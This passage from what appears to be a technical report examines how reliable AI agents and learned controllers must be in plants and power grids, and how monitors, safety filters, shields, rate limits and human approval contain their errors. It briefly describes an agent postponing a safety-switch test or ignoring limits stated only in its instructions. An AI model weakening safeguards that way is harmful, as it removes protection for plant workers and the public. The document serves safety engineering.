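| SIL 4 | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands | Fewer than 1 in 100 million hours |

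The tank's protection has to meet SIL 3, which limits the rate of *dangerous failures*, meaning those that stop the safety function from doing its job. The limit covers everything the function relies on, so engineers add up the hourly dangerous failure rates of the sensor, the logic and the actuator, according to Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure [h-1] (PFH)*. If those three together fail dangerously 8 times in 10 million hours, the function meets only SIL 2. Adding an AI component that fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours would take the whole function below SIL 1.

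An agent that only does ordinary control work needs no SIL. But under IEC 61508, designers may not claim fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours for an ordinary control system unless they build it to the standard for safety systems. How reliable an agent must be depends heavily on what else protects the plant. The agent at the tank can be wrong once in five years because other equipment stops the filling, but without that equipment it could be wrong only once in 10,000 years.

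### What a test without failures can show

The most direct evidence for a low failure rate is a long run without failures. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of *r* per hour, the probability of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−rT). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *r*, the test must be long enough that a system failing at rate *r* would have had at most a 5% chance of passing:

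e^(−rT) ≤ 0.05, so T ≥ ln 20 ÷ r ≈ 3 ÷ r

The test for SIL 1, whose limit is one failure in 100,000 hours, takes 300,000 hours, or about 34 years. Each higher level takes ten times as long as the one below, so SIL 4 takes about 34,000 years. If one failure occurs during the SIL 1 test, it takes 54 years instead of 34.

The same formula shows that the field trials described earlier can establish little about safety, even if we assume that they had no dangerous failures.

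| Record | Hours | Supports a claim of less than one dangerous failure in |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation column at Yokkaichi, 35 days | 840 | 12 days |
| Data-centre controller trained on operating records | 2,000 | 4 weeks |
| One plant running for three years | 26,000 | 1 year |
| 100 similar plants running for three years | 2.6 million | 100 years |

The last row shows why a company with many similar sites can learn much faster than a company with one. That row is valid only if the test conditions match those in service, the failure rate stays constant, and somebody recognises every dangerous failure, including those that did no damage. The software must also stay the same, because a new version may have faults that the old one lacked. This is hard to ensure with a language model that its supplier updates every few months.

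A protection system that rarely acts is easier to test because engineers can create the demands themselves. Showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. A simulator could run that many overloads in an afternoon, so the main difficulty is making them realistic.

In 1993 two papers turned this arithmetic into a general argument against claims of very high software reliability. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* showed that statistical methods need an impractical amount of testing at the failure rates that life-critical systems require. It also found that models that extrapolate from the decline in failures as programmers fix faults do not remove the need for so much testing.

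In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion by asking what a person should believe after watching software run without failure. Someone who starts with no view about the failure rate and sees 35 days without a failure should give about even odds on another 35. They argued that requirements for the most critical software are often too strict for anyone to demonstrate that they have been met, even where engineers may be able to meet them. In a 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they recalled that a requirement of less than one failure in a billion hours had prompted the 1993 paper.

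*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, its highest safety integrity level, but also says that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

### Can other evidence shorten the test?

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. They may have proved parts of the code correct, or have years of experience with a similar controller. At very low failure rates, most of their confidence comes from this prior evidence rather than from the test. Suppose a controller fails dangerously either once in 100 million hours or once in 10,000. Engineers who consider both equally likely and then see 10,000 hours without failure should be 73% confident that they have the better controller. If they were already 90% confident, the test should raise their confidence only to 96%. The true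 failure rate could also lie between these two. A controller that fails once in a million hours would pass the same test 99% of the time, although it fails 100 times as often as the better one.

Simulation can supply the missing hours. A simulator that runs 1,000 times faster than the plant, on 1,000 computers, covers 34,000 years in under two weeks. However, the result applies only to conditions that the simulator contains. If a condition outside the simulator occurs once in ten years, and the agent responds dangerously one time in ten, that alone produces one failure per 100 years, a rate more than 100 times the SIL 4 limit.

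Another reply is to use redundant controllers. Two controllers that each fail once in 1,000 demands would fail together only once in a million if their failures were independent. But if 5% of each controller's failures also affect the other, they fail together once in 20,000 demands. Butler and Finelli argued that experiments cannot establish independence at such low rates, because they would need as many hours as the original test. *Modelling software design diversity*, by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, reports clear evidence that using separately developed versions improves reliability over a single version, though researchers disagree about how much. The case for redundancy is much weaker with two copies of the same language model, because they share their training and the same misleading alarm may cause both to fail.

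Staged release lets an operator collect evidence while the agent is in use. The agent first advises, then controls equipment where a mistake would do little harm, and gains authority as its record grows. Strigini and Fenton (1996), in *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, considered a sound demonstration of very high dependability impossible before operation, which does not rule out one afterwards. However, the public bears the risk while the evidence accumulates. A good record at one stage is also weak evidence of reliability at the next if the agent gains new powers.

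These replies make more modest claims possible for a new AI agent, but they don't justify a claim of one failure in 100 million hours. Littlewood likewise concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be scientifically justified. The sensible response is to design the plant so that modest reliability from the agent is enough.

### How errors add up over a long task

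A language-model agent may take dozens of steps to finish a job, such as reading a pump's history, checking for spare parts and booking a technician. If the job requires every step to succeed, and each succeeds with probability *p* independently of the others, the chance of completing *n* steps is pⁿ. With 99% success per step, the agent completes a 100-step job 37% of the time. Raising the per-step rate to 99.9% increases this to 90%, and raising it to 99.99% increases it to 99%.

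Errors at different steps are often not independent. An agent that misidentifies the pump at the start may get every later step wrong. If all its errors fell in one job out of 100, it could average 99% success per step and still finish 99% of its jobs. An error can also make later ones more likely, because a language model works from its own earlier output. Its success rate per step then falls as the job goes on, so a forecast based on the first few steps will be too optimistic.

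Error recovery can change the result even more. An agent that makes a mistake in 1% of its steps but notices and fixes nine in ten of those mistakes does as well as one that errs in 0.1% of its steps, so it completes 90% of its jobs instead of 37%. This works only for mistakes the agent can undo, such as an error in a draft work order, and not for releasing chemicals from a tank.

The formula suits learned controllers less well. A controller that acts every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year, and at 99.99% success it would choose about ten bad settings. Most would probably do no harm, since the controller can correct them five minutes later, once the next sensor reading shows their effect. Errors in a closed loop are dangerous when they persist, for example when a stuck sensor keeps giving the controller the same false reading.

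### How reliable are today's agents?

The best-known measure of what language-model agents can do is the *time horizon*, used by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in 2026, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its current tasks are too short.

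This is fast progress, but succeeding half the time is a very low standard for infrastructure. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is several times shorter, and a system that fails one time in five would not meet even the SIL 1 limit of one failure in ten. If errors arrived at a constant rate, an agent with a 12-hour horizon at 50% would have a horizon of just under four hours at 80%. It would reach 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes, and 99.9% on tasks of about one minute. METR's tasks come mostly from software and related fields, so they don't show how an agent would handle a pumping station. The horizon also doesn't distinguish between an agent that fails by giving up and one that fails by deleting a database.

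An average success rate also doesn't show whether an agent is consistent. Two measures based on repeated attempts at a task do. *pass@k* is the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in *k* attempts, and *pass^k* is the chance that it succeeds every time. Both agents in the table succeed on 80% of attempts overall.

| | Agent A: always succeeds on 80% of tasks, never on the rest | Agent B: has an 80% chance on every task |
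|---|---|---|
| At least one success in five (pass@5) | 80% | 99.97% |
| Five successes in five (pass^5) | 80% | 33% |

Agent B is better for a programmer who can run an agent five times and keep the best result. A control room usually gets one attempt. Agent A is much safer there, because engineers can find out which tasks it fails and give those to someone else.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, extended this idea to 12 measures and applied them to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The measures cover whether an agent behaves the same way each time (consistency), whether it copes with small changes (robustness), whether it can identify when it is likely to be wrong (predictability), and how much harm its errors do (safety). The team used 165 tasks involving web research and work with files, and 26 involving airline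 customer service, such as bookings and refunds. They ran every task five times, reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random 20% of the time.

The models became much more accurate over those two years, but their overall reliability improved only a little. It rose moderately in customer service and barely at all in the research tasks. Outcomes varied from run to run even with the randomness setting at zero, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the same request was worded differently. An operator who words a question slightly differently from a colleague could therefore get a worse answer.

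The newer models' stated confidence matched their average success rate more closely, but they were not always less confident in the cases they got wrong. On the research tasks, their ability to give lower confidence to wrong answers had not clearly improved, and some of the latest models were worse at it. The low-confidence warnings that grid researchers want from an assistant depend on this ability.

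Safety improved more clearly. The latest models broke fewer customer service rules, and most violations were minor. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall score because an average can hide a rare catastrophe.

Some of these results could change with a different test. The team used one software framework per set of tasks and a language model to judge safety, and all three model developers have since released newer models. The sample is also too small to support strong claims about rare failures. If an agent had passed all 130 customer-service runs, that would support a claim that it fails less than once in about 43 runs, assuming repeated runs of the same task count as separate evidence.

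Evidence from actual infrastructure is even scarcer. Neither Luo's building trials nor the competitions on a simulated power grid provide a rate of dangerous failures per hour in service, and the announcements of language-model agents for plants included no reliability figures.

### When conditions change

All these results describe an agent under test conditions, and they may no longer hold under distribution shift, when the conditions differ from those in the test. ISO/IEC TR 5469 distinguishes two forms of shift that develop over time. In *data drift*, the inputs change, for example because a new season brings unfamiliar temperatures or a technician replaces a sensor with one that reads slightly higher. In *concept drift*, the correct response to the same input changes. If a company speeds up a machine, a distance that used to be safe for a nearby worker may no longer be, even though the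 distance sensor works as before.

Both can happen at once in extreme weather. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, had prepared for an extreme peak in demand of about 67 gigawatts in the winter of 2020–21. In February 2021, an unusually severe storm pushed demand above 69 gigawatts. The cold also froze equipment at power stations and disrupted their supply of natural gas, and many stations could not run as a result when homes most needed heating. Operators had to disconnect as much as 20 gigawatts of demand to keep the grid from collapsing, according to the joint inquiry by the US energy regulator, FERC, and the grid reliability body, NERC.

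No AI agent caused these failures, but one could have made them worse. A controller trained on milder winters would have learned that cold weather raises demand and that power stations mostly keep running. It might have planned to meet the peak with gas plants that were about to fail. Texas had suffered a smaller version of the same problem in February 2011. That event was the most useful warning, and training data that began in 2012 would have left it out.

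A simulator built from the same records would have had the same gap, and a controller could have scored perfectly in it. Training can also amplify the effect of the simulator's errors. If a simulator slightly overstates how well a pump cools at low speed, training pushes the controller towards low speed because it looks more effective than it is.

Engineers can test for some of this in advance. They can leave the worst winter out of the training data and see how the controller handles it, or vary the simulator's assumptions to find out which ones matter. Once the agent is running, other software can watch for inputs unlike those in training. ISO/IEC TR 5469 recommends looking for drift but warns that monitoring and updates create safety problems too, since someone has to know when it is safe to install an update and whether it has worked. An update that fixes the controller's response to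 cold weather also makes its earlier hours of operation weaker evidence of its reliability.

### What the safety standards allow

Most established safety standards do not cover AI, and some forbid it. To help decide where AI might fit, ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and check Class I with existing safety standards. Class II also requires additional methods, and Class III has no known adequate methods. The technical report then considers what the AI does.

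| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make decisions in a safety system | Decides when to cut the pump's power |
| A2 | Works in a safety system without making its decisions | Checks the float switch for faults |
| B1 and B2 | Helps engineers develop a safety system | Generates test cases for its software |
| C | Lies outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | Controls the pump, so its errors make the float switch act more often |
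| D | Cannot affect the safety function, because of strict separation | Answers billing questions on an isolated network |

Engineers can use any class at level D under existing safety principles, but Class III has no recognised route to approval at levels A to C. Deep neural networks are likely to be Class II or III. A small learned controller with a fixed network might qualify as Class II, but a general-purpose language-model agent looks much more like Class III.

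Level C matters most for the systems in use today. A controller belongs at level C rather than level D if its mistakes change how often the safety equipment has to act, even if the company leaves that equipment alone, as the companies did at Yokkaichi. At levels A to C, ISO/IEC TR 5469 also assumes that learning stops before the system goes into service, which would seem to exclude a controller that retrains every day, like the one in Luo's trials. The report is guidance, however, and imposes no requirements.

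The first part of its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, contains requirements for AI inside safety functions and for conventional safety functions that protect against AI, according to the German standards body DIN's project notice *Artificial intelligence*. The series was still incomplete in 2026. The comment period on a draft of the third part, which gives examples, closed on 11 April that year, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

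A third edition of IEC 61508 will also address AI. Under the 2025 draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, its first part applies to Class I software and, together with ISO/IEC TS 22440, to Class II. Class III appears only in a note that lets engineers apply SILs to the hardware that runs it. BSI's draft scope for the software part mentions Classes II and III in a phrase without a verb, so it is unclear whether that part covers them.

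The final vote on the first part closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives an expected publication date of early 2027. If the final text keeps the draft's approach, companies will have a recognised way to justify using some learned controllers in safety functions, but probably not language-model agents.

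## How can engineers limit the harm of a wrong action?

A plant can be safe even if nobody fully trusts its controller, as long as a simpler system limits what the controller can do. The agent that filled the chemical tank could be allowed one mistake in five years because separate equipment stopped the filling. Engineers can then concentrate their proofs and tests on the simpler system. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. The simpler system only has to keep the plant safe, or make it safe again, when engineers can no longer rely on the AI, so it doesn't have to match the AI's performance.

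A small water tank can illustrate each method. The tank has a floor area of 10 m² and overflows at 5 m. Households draw 2 m³ a minute, and an AI agent controls a pump that adds up to 4 m³ a minute. At full flow the water level rises by 0.2 m a minute, so a tank filled to 4.5 m overflows in two and a half minutes.

### Separate safety equipment

The final safeguard is a safety instrumented system, the separate shutdown equipment described earlier. In this tank, it cuts power to the pump when the level reaches a fixed height, and the pump stays off until a person resets it.

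Engineers choose the shutdown height by working back from the height at which the water would overflow, which is 5 m in this example. Suppose the pump takes 30 seconds to stop, and the worst case is a blocked outlet with the pump at full flow, which raises the level by 0.4 m a minute. The level would rise 0.2 m while the pump stops, so the system has to start the shutdown at 4.8 m or lower.

This protection works only while it stays independent of the agent. If the agent and the safety system use the same level sensor, one fault can give both a wrong reading. A jammed float switch looks like a working one until the water reaches it, so technicians have to test it regularly. An agent that schedules maintenance could weaken the protection by postponing the test, even without access to the switch. CISA lists the bypassing of safety processes among the risks of adding AI to operational technology.

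With the pump shut down, households would empty the tank in about 24 minutes. Engineers therefore add less drastic safeguards that act earlier and keep the water flowing.

### Switching to a simpler controller

The *Simplex architecture* has three parts: a high-performance controller that engineers don't need to verify, a simple controller that they have verified, and a monitor that selects which one runs. The monitor must switch to the simple controller while it can still recover the system.

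The tank's simple controller could turn the pump off above 4 m and on below 3 m. Suppose the monitor checks the level every 30 seconds. At full flow, the level could rise by 0.1 m before the next check and another 0.1 m while the pump stops. To avoid triggering the shutdown at 4.8 m, the monitor has to switch to the simple controller at 4.6 m. It should return control to the agent only at a much lower level, or control may keep switching between the two.

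*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the method on real hardware. A neural network balanced a rod upright at the end of a rotating arm. Every two milliseconds, a monitor combined the angles and speeds into an instability index, where 0 meant perfect balance and 1 marked the edge of the region from which the simple controller could recover. At 1 the simple controller took over, and the network got control back only when the index fell to 0.1. In one demonstration, a hard push made the network lose control of the rod. The monitor switched to the simple controller, which restored the balance, and the network then resumed control.

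The network ran on the same chip as the safety functions but in a separate virtual machine, so that a crash or cyberattack on one side would not affect the other. The monitor also checked for late outputs from the network. The slowest of 10,000 measured cycles took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available.

The experiment also shows how hard it is to fully guarantee safety. The monitor checked only the rod's current state, so a single bad command could in principle push the rod beyond recovery before the next check. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires predicting the next state, but they left this out because the hardware was limited and the problem never occurred in their tests. They also simulated points on the edge of the recoverable region, varying the pendulum's properties by 5%. They found no unsafe point that the monitor would have classified as safe, though such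 sampling can't rule one out.

Other versions relax parts of the design. In traditional Simplex, the simple controller stays in charge permanently after a switch. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) lets the neural controller take back control and retrains it after its mistakes. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof that the backup controller is safe with checks during operation, so a second neural network can serve as the backup. In the paper's case study, the design prevented collisions among simulated F-16 aircraft even though the controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands.

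### Correcting one command at a time

A safety filter leaves the agent in charge and changes only its unsafe commands. One common type uses a *control barrier function*, a number that is positive while the plant is safe and reaches zero at the limit. For the tank, this number is the remaining headroom, 5 m minus the level. The filter lets the headroom shrink by no more than a set fraction each minute, here 0.1:

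(inflow − outflow) ÷ area ≤ 0.1 × (5 − level)

so inflow ≤ outflow + area × 0.1 × (5 − level)

At 4.5 m, the maximum permitted inflow is 2 + 10 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 2.5 m³ a minute. If the agent requests 4, the filter reduces it to 2.5, but a request for 2.3 passes unchanged. As the tank fills, the permitted inflow falls towards 2, so the level approaches 5 m without reaching it. The filter has to keep recalculating, because the tank would be full after ten minutes if the pump stayed at 2.5.

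Now suppose the sensor reads 0.4 m too low, showing 4.5 m when the water is at 4.9 m. The correct limit is 2 + 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 2.1 m³ a minute, but the filter still permits 2.5. If the agent keeps requesting the maximum, the tank overflows in a little over two minutes, while the filter's calculation shows no violation.

A wrong model can have the same effect. If a partly blocked outlet lets out only 1 m³ a minute but the filter's model still uses 2, a tank that starts at 4.5 m overflows in about four minutes, even with a perfect level sensor. Engineers can allow for such errors by adding a margin. If they expect the sensor to read up to 0.4 m low, they can set the filter's limit at 4.6 m instead of 5 m. This protects against the faulty reading but leaves the top 0.4 m of the tank unused when the sensor is accurate.

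In simulations, a good filter can remove violations with almost no loss of performance. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested one on a standard problem, balancing a pole on a moving cart. The results below are averages of three training runs.

| Learned controller | Steps outside the safety limits | Performance score |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 23.0% | 88.5 |
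| Penalty for violations during training | 21.8% | 54.4 |
| Barrier filter | 0% | 88.6 |

The penalty hardly reduced violations, and its score varied widely between runs. The filter's success across the simulated tasks depended mainly on how accurately its model predicted what would happen next. That accuracy is hard to maintain in a plant with ageing pumps and changing demand.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) found a similar pattern in simulated safety tasks. With a valid filter, the learned controller had no violations and scored at least as well as the alternatives. An approximate filter that sometimes made mistakes sharply reduced violations but did not eliminate them.

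Counting violations is not enough to evaluate a safety filter, because a filter that always shut off a tank's pump would never let the tank overflow. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which includes a simulated four-tank system, also measures how far each filter's commands differ from those the controller requested.

### Planning several steps ahead

Checking each command separately can fail when one action restricts the next. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) gives the example of a tank that must never overflow or run dry, with an inflow switch that has to stay in each position for at least three time steps. If a step lasts one minute, starting the example pump at full flow raises the water level by at least 0.6 m before the pump is allowed to stop. At a level of 4.5 m, a check covering only the first minute would approve the command,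 but the tank would overflow before the three minutes were up.

To prevent this with a *shield*, engineers list the forbidden states and build a simplified model of the plant. A program then works backwards from the forbidden states, marking every state from which the plant could be forced into one, whatever the controller does. During operation, the shield blocks any action that could lead to a marked state. For this pump, it would block any command to start full flow above 4.4 m. In the shielding paper, simulated controllers learned the best policy with or without a shield, but much faster with one.

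*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) found that controllers trained with a shield outperformed those that were given one only after training. A controller trained without a shield may learn a strategy that depends on unsafe actions, and that strategy works badly once a shield blocks them. Larger penalties for violations made the unshielded controllers safer but, as with the pole, did not guarantee safety.

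*Learning Safe and Optimal Control Strategies for Storm Water Detention Ponds* (Goorden, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) applied a related method to a model of a real pond near Aarhus, Denmark. The pond holds rainwater so that dirt can settle before the water is released into a stream. The software first found the valve settings that would prevent an overflow under any rainfall within the forecast's range. Reinforcement learning then chose among those settings to let as much dirt settle as possible.

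When the water started 100 cm above its permanent level, the existing fixed valve setting let the pond overflow in one of ten simulated runs. The learned strategy prevented overflows but kept the water lower, which raised the penalty for poor settling by 22%. When the pond started at its permanent level, the learned strategy lowered that penalty by 18%, so its effect on settling depended on how much spare room the pond had.

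When the pond's water level started at 150 cm, the software reported that no strategy could guarantee safety. This warning is useful because staff could release water early or alert people downstream. But the guarantees apply only if the length and intensity of each shower are within 10% of the forecast, so a heavier storm could still make the pond overflow.

Building a shield also takes considerable expertise, because engineers often have to simplify a realistic environment without losing anything that matters for safety, according to *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). If they leave a pipe out of the model, for example, the shield can't account for it.

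### Trying an action in a simulator

A power grid has too many possible states for an engineer to list the safe ones in advance. Software can instead simulate each proposed action just before carrying it out. One test is *N-1 security*, the rule that a grid should survive the loss of any one element. *Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023) describes how an agent can check this by simulating the action, disconnecting one line in the simulation, and recording the heaviest load on any remaining line. The agent repeats this for the other lines and ranks the actions by their worst result.

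Suppose an agent has two ways to relieve an overloaded line:

| Action | Heaviest load now | Heaviest load after the worst single line failure |
|---|---|---|
| A | 85% of the limit | 112% |
| B | 93% of the limit | 98% |

Action A looks better than action B if the agent ignores possible failures, but only B leaves the grid secure. Checking for failures takes a lot of computing, since ten candidate actions on a grid with 100 lines require about 1,000 simulations.

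*Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) added this check to an agent's ten preferred actions. On a competition grid, the agent's average score rose from 43.8 to 44.4, where 80 means completing every scenario. Its median survival time rose from 1,293 steps to 1,299 out of a possible 2,016. These gains are small compared with the variation between test runs, and the median score fell slightly. The check doesn't guarantee N-1 security, because the agent skipped it when every action failed and because it left out one line whose loss always led to a cascade. The developers intend the software only to advise operators.

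A simpler check tests each action only against the grid as it is. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) simulated each action one step ahead and blocked it if the simulation showed an overloaded line. The main test disconnected a line on a small simulated grid and ran for up to 200 steps.

| Agent | Average steps survived | Peak line load | Actions blocked per run |
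|---|---|---|---|
| Learned agent alone | 50 | 121% of the limit | 0 |
| With the simulation check | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level agent with the check | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The check tripled the survival time, but lines still exceeded their limits. This is probably partly because the software replaced each blocked action with no action, which can leave a line overloaded. The two-level agent, which separates planning from execution, did best, and the check rarely intervened, so most of the agent's advantage probably came from better decisions. On a much larger grid, every version survived all 200 steps. Adding the check to the two-level agent reduced its peak load there from 98% to 87%, but the plain learned agent peaked at only 88% without the check.

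These numbers deserve caution because the paper is a single-author preprint that still contains drafting notes, and its main test averaged results over only 20 runs. Malik also says safety is guaranteed regardless of the agent's quality, but the 114% peak contradicts this.

A simulator can also repeat the agent's mistake. In the earlier example, an agent overloaded a power line because it didn't know that a neighbouring line was down for maintenance. A simulator using the same outdated information would have approved the order. The simulator needs its own up-to-date data, and ideally a model that a different team built.

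*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) proposes a similar sequence for AI agents in data centres and communications networks, in which a digital twin, or live simulated copy, tests each decision before other software carries it out. This could suit a language-model agent, provided its plan consists of actions the twin can simulate. A free-text work order would first have to be translated into specific changes to equipment.

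### Permissions and speed limits

Some limits need no prediction. If the pump's local controller rejects any flow above 3 m³ a minute, a tank at 4.5 m takes at least five minutes to overflow instead of two and a half. A limit on the rate of change can delay the overflow further. If the agent can raise the flow by only 0.1 m³ a minute each minute, starting from 2 m³ a minute, the tank takes at least ten minutes to overflow. The agent should still be able to reduce the flow at once, because a limit that slowed an emergency stop would be dangerous.

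Such limits are especially important for language-model agents, because nobody can build a shield for every command an agent might type into a general-purpose terminal. But if the agent can control the pump only through a tool that accepts a number from 0 to 3, engineers can check that number the same way they check a learned controller's output. The tool or the pump's controller has to enforce the limit, because the agent may misread or ignore a limit that appears only in its instructions.

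Google DeepMind (2018) reports that Google's data-centre cooling system has eight safety mechanisms, which combine several of these methods. The local control system checks the AI's actions, as described earlier. The AI's own software also removes actions with uncertain benefits and tests the chosen action against the operators' constraints. The local check would still work if an error affected only the AI's software, but both checks could miss a danger that nobody had written down as a constraint.

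### Falling back to ordinary control

A fallback has to work when the agent gives a bad answer, a late one or none at all. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that in Luo's building trials, the conventional controller could take over if no permitted action remained. The agent and the conventional controller ran on alternate days during the trials, so the staff knew that the fallback worked. A fallback left unused for three years may have outdated settings or a failed sensor.

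CISA recommends that operators set performance and safety thresholds for returning to non-AI control, and plan how to bypass or replace a failed AI system. At the tank, operators could switch to non-AI control when the level rises above 4.6 m, a reading is more than one minute old, or two sensors disagree by more than 0.2 m. Holding the last command would be a poor fallback because a pump left at 4 m³ a minute would soon flood the tank.

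The handover can also cause trouble. If the conventional controller starts from the settings it had last winter, it may change the flow abruptly. The controller should track the plant's current state while the agent is in charge, so that it can take over from that state.

Manual control can serve as the fallback only if staff can take over before the harm occurs. If a tank can overflow in two and a half minutes and a technician needs ten to reach the pump, automatic control has to take over first. Manual control is more realistic for a reservoir that takes hours to fill, if enough trained staff are on duty.

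### Reading plant data without a way in

Many AI tools need a plant's data but don't need to control its equipment. A maintenance agent, for example, needs a pump's history. If the agent can log in to the plant's network to fetch that data, anyone who takes over the agent may be able to reach the pump through the same connection.

In *push-based* transfer, a computer inside the plant initiates each connection and sends a copy of the readings to a database outside. The agent reads the copy and never opens a connection into the plant. *One-way* transfer also makes return traffic impossible, for instance by using a fibre-optic link with a transmitter on the plant's side and only a receiver on the other. CISA recommends push-based designs without lasting access to the plant, and one-way transfer when data has to go to business networks.

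This stops the agent from sending commands, but the agent's data can still be wrong. If the transfer stops at noon, the agent may still be analysing the noon readings at three o'clock. Each reading therefore needs a time stamp, and the agent should reject readings that are too old.

One-way transfer also cannot support direct control, because a command needs a path back to the pump. Engineers can restrict that path with a filter that accepts only a flow setting, and place the filter on the plant's side, where the agent cannot change it.

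### When stopping is not safe

Many of these methods assume that the plant has a safe state to return to. A controller can usually just stop filling a chemical tank, but a power grid has to balance supply and demand every second, and switching it off would itself be a disaster. A fallback for a grid therefore has to keep the grid running, perhaps at higher cost, instead of just stopping the agent.

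The safe action can also change with the circumstances. Shutting the pump protects the example tank from overflowing, but it may leave firefighters without water a short time later. Engineers have to decide in advance which danger takes priority, and the safeguard needs enough information to detect which one is present.

Faulty sensors are easier to deal with, but the problem can't be completely solved. If three sensors show 4.9, 4.9 and 4.5 m and the third is wrong, the middle value is still correct. This method fails when the same fault affects all three, such as ice in a shared pipe. CISA suggests that staff learn to check AI output against other evidence, including vibration, temperature and what they can see or hear.

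Advice is harder to contain than direct action because an operator who follows a bad recommendation uses their own access rights, so limits on the agent's account have no effect. Engineers can help by placing the filter next to the equipment and applying it to every command, whether it comes from an agent or an operator. A grid simulator could also test a recommendation before the operator sees it.

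None of these checks can correct an omission, such as a repair order that was never sent because an agent wrongly marked a pump as healthy. Inspection dates that the agent cannot change would catch some of these mistakes, and a standby pump would limit the damage from others.

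## Can a human supervisor catch the agent's errors?

Automatic limits can block a command that breaks a rule, but an agent can also make bad decisions that engineers didn't write a rule for. Many companies rely on a person to catch those decisions, by approving each action before the agent carries it out or by monitoring the agent and stepping in when something looks wrong.

A supervisor needs enough time to act, accurate information, the skill to judge what the agent is doing, enough attention, and the authority to stop it. A shortage of any one of these can make the others useless. An engineer who recognises a bad order within seconds still can't stop it if only a manager is allowed to cancel it.

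Some companies don't know what their AI systems can do, so they don't know what to supervise. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* (2026) describes a survey by the SANS Institute, which sells cybersecurity training. Respondents said that 26% of the AI systems they had in operation at industrial sites could write data or commands back to the control system, and they were unsure about another 26%. Such a system often combines products from an AI company, a cloud host and an equipment maker, and none of the three companies documents what the combination can do.

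### How much time is there?

If a power line can tolerate an overload for 20 minutes and a power station needs 12 minutes to relieve it, the decision has to come within 8 minutes of the overload starting.

Much of that time goes on tasks other than judging the agent's order. Suppose the agent takes one minute to detect the overload and prepare an order, the engineer takes two to leave another task and open it, and a check in a simulator takes three. That leaves two minutes for the decision. The engineer must also know which remedies are available, since some equipment needs a cooldown period before it can switch again. Mussi and colleagues add that a decision may involve field crews or neighbouring grid operators, although operating rules name a lead operator in advance. A telephone call to one of these groups could take up the remaining two minutes.

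The company must also decide what the agent does if nobody answers in time. If the agent waits, the line disconnects, but if it goes ahead, it acts without approval and the supervisor has only had a chance to object. Going ahead may be reasonable for a remedy that engineers have tested many times, but not for an action that could release chemicals.

A supervisor who monitors the agent instead of approving its orders may not see an error right away. If the agent sends the wrong order to the power station, the line loads may look normal for most of the next 12 minutes. To catch the mistake earlier, the supervisor has to look at the order itself and work out what it will do.

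People have more time to review plans than emergency orders. Grid operators distinguish preventive actions, which they plan when they can foresee a problem, from remedial actions, which they take as it happens. An engineer might spend an hour on tomorrow's preventive plan. Railway staff may have up to a few hours to plan around a temporary obstruction.

### How much attention does each approval get?

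A person who approves 1,000 actions in an eight-hour shift has 29 seconds for each, with no breaks. Suppose that one of the 1,000 is harmful, and that the reviewer stops 90% of harmful actions and wrongly stops 5% of the others:

good actions stopped = 999 × 0.05 ≈ 50

harmful actions stopped = 1 × 0.90 = 0.9

Over ten such shifts, the reviewer stops about 500 good actions and nine harmful ones, or 55 good ones for each harmful one. The review is still worthwhile if a harmful action does more than 55 times as much damage as a needless delay. That could easily be true on a power grid, but perhaps not in an office building where the agent adjusts the air conditioning.

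But the reviewer may not be able to keep this up. If each stopped action takes five minutes to investigate, the investigations fill more than four hours of the shift and leave about 14 seconds for each initial decision. The reviewer also learns that nearly every suspicion is a false alarm. The easiest response is to approve actions faster and stop fewer of them, which researchers call *approval fatigue*.

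Learned controllers rarely cause approval fatigue because nobody approves their individual commands. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 96 decisions in an eight-hour shift, and operators watch the resulting temperatures or levels instead. Approval fatigue is more likely with language-model agents, which often ask permission before they use a tool.

### The ironies of automation

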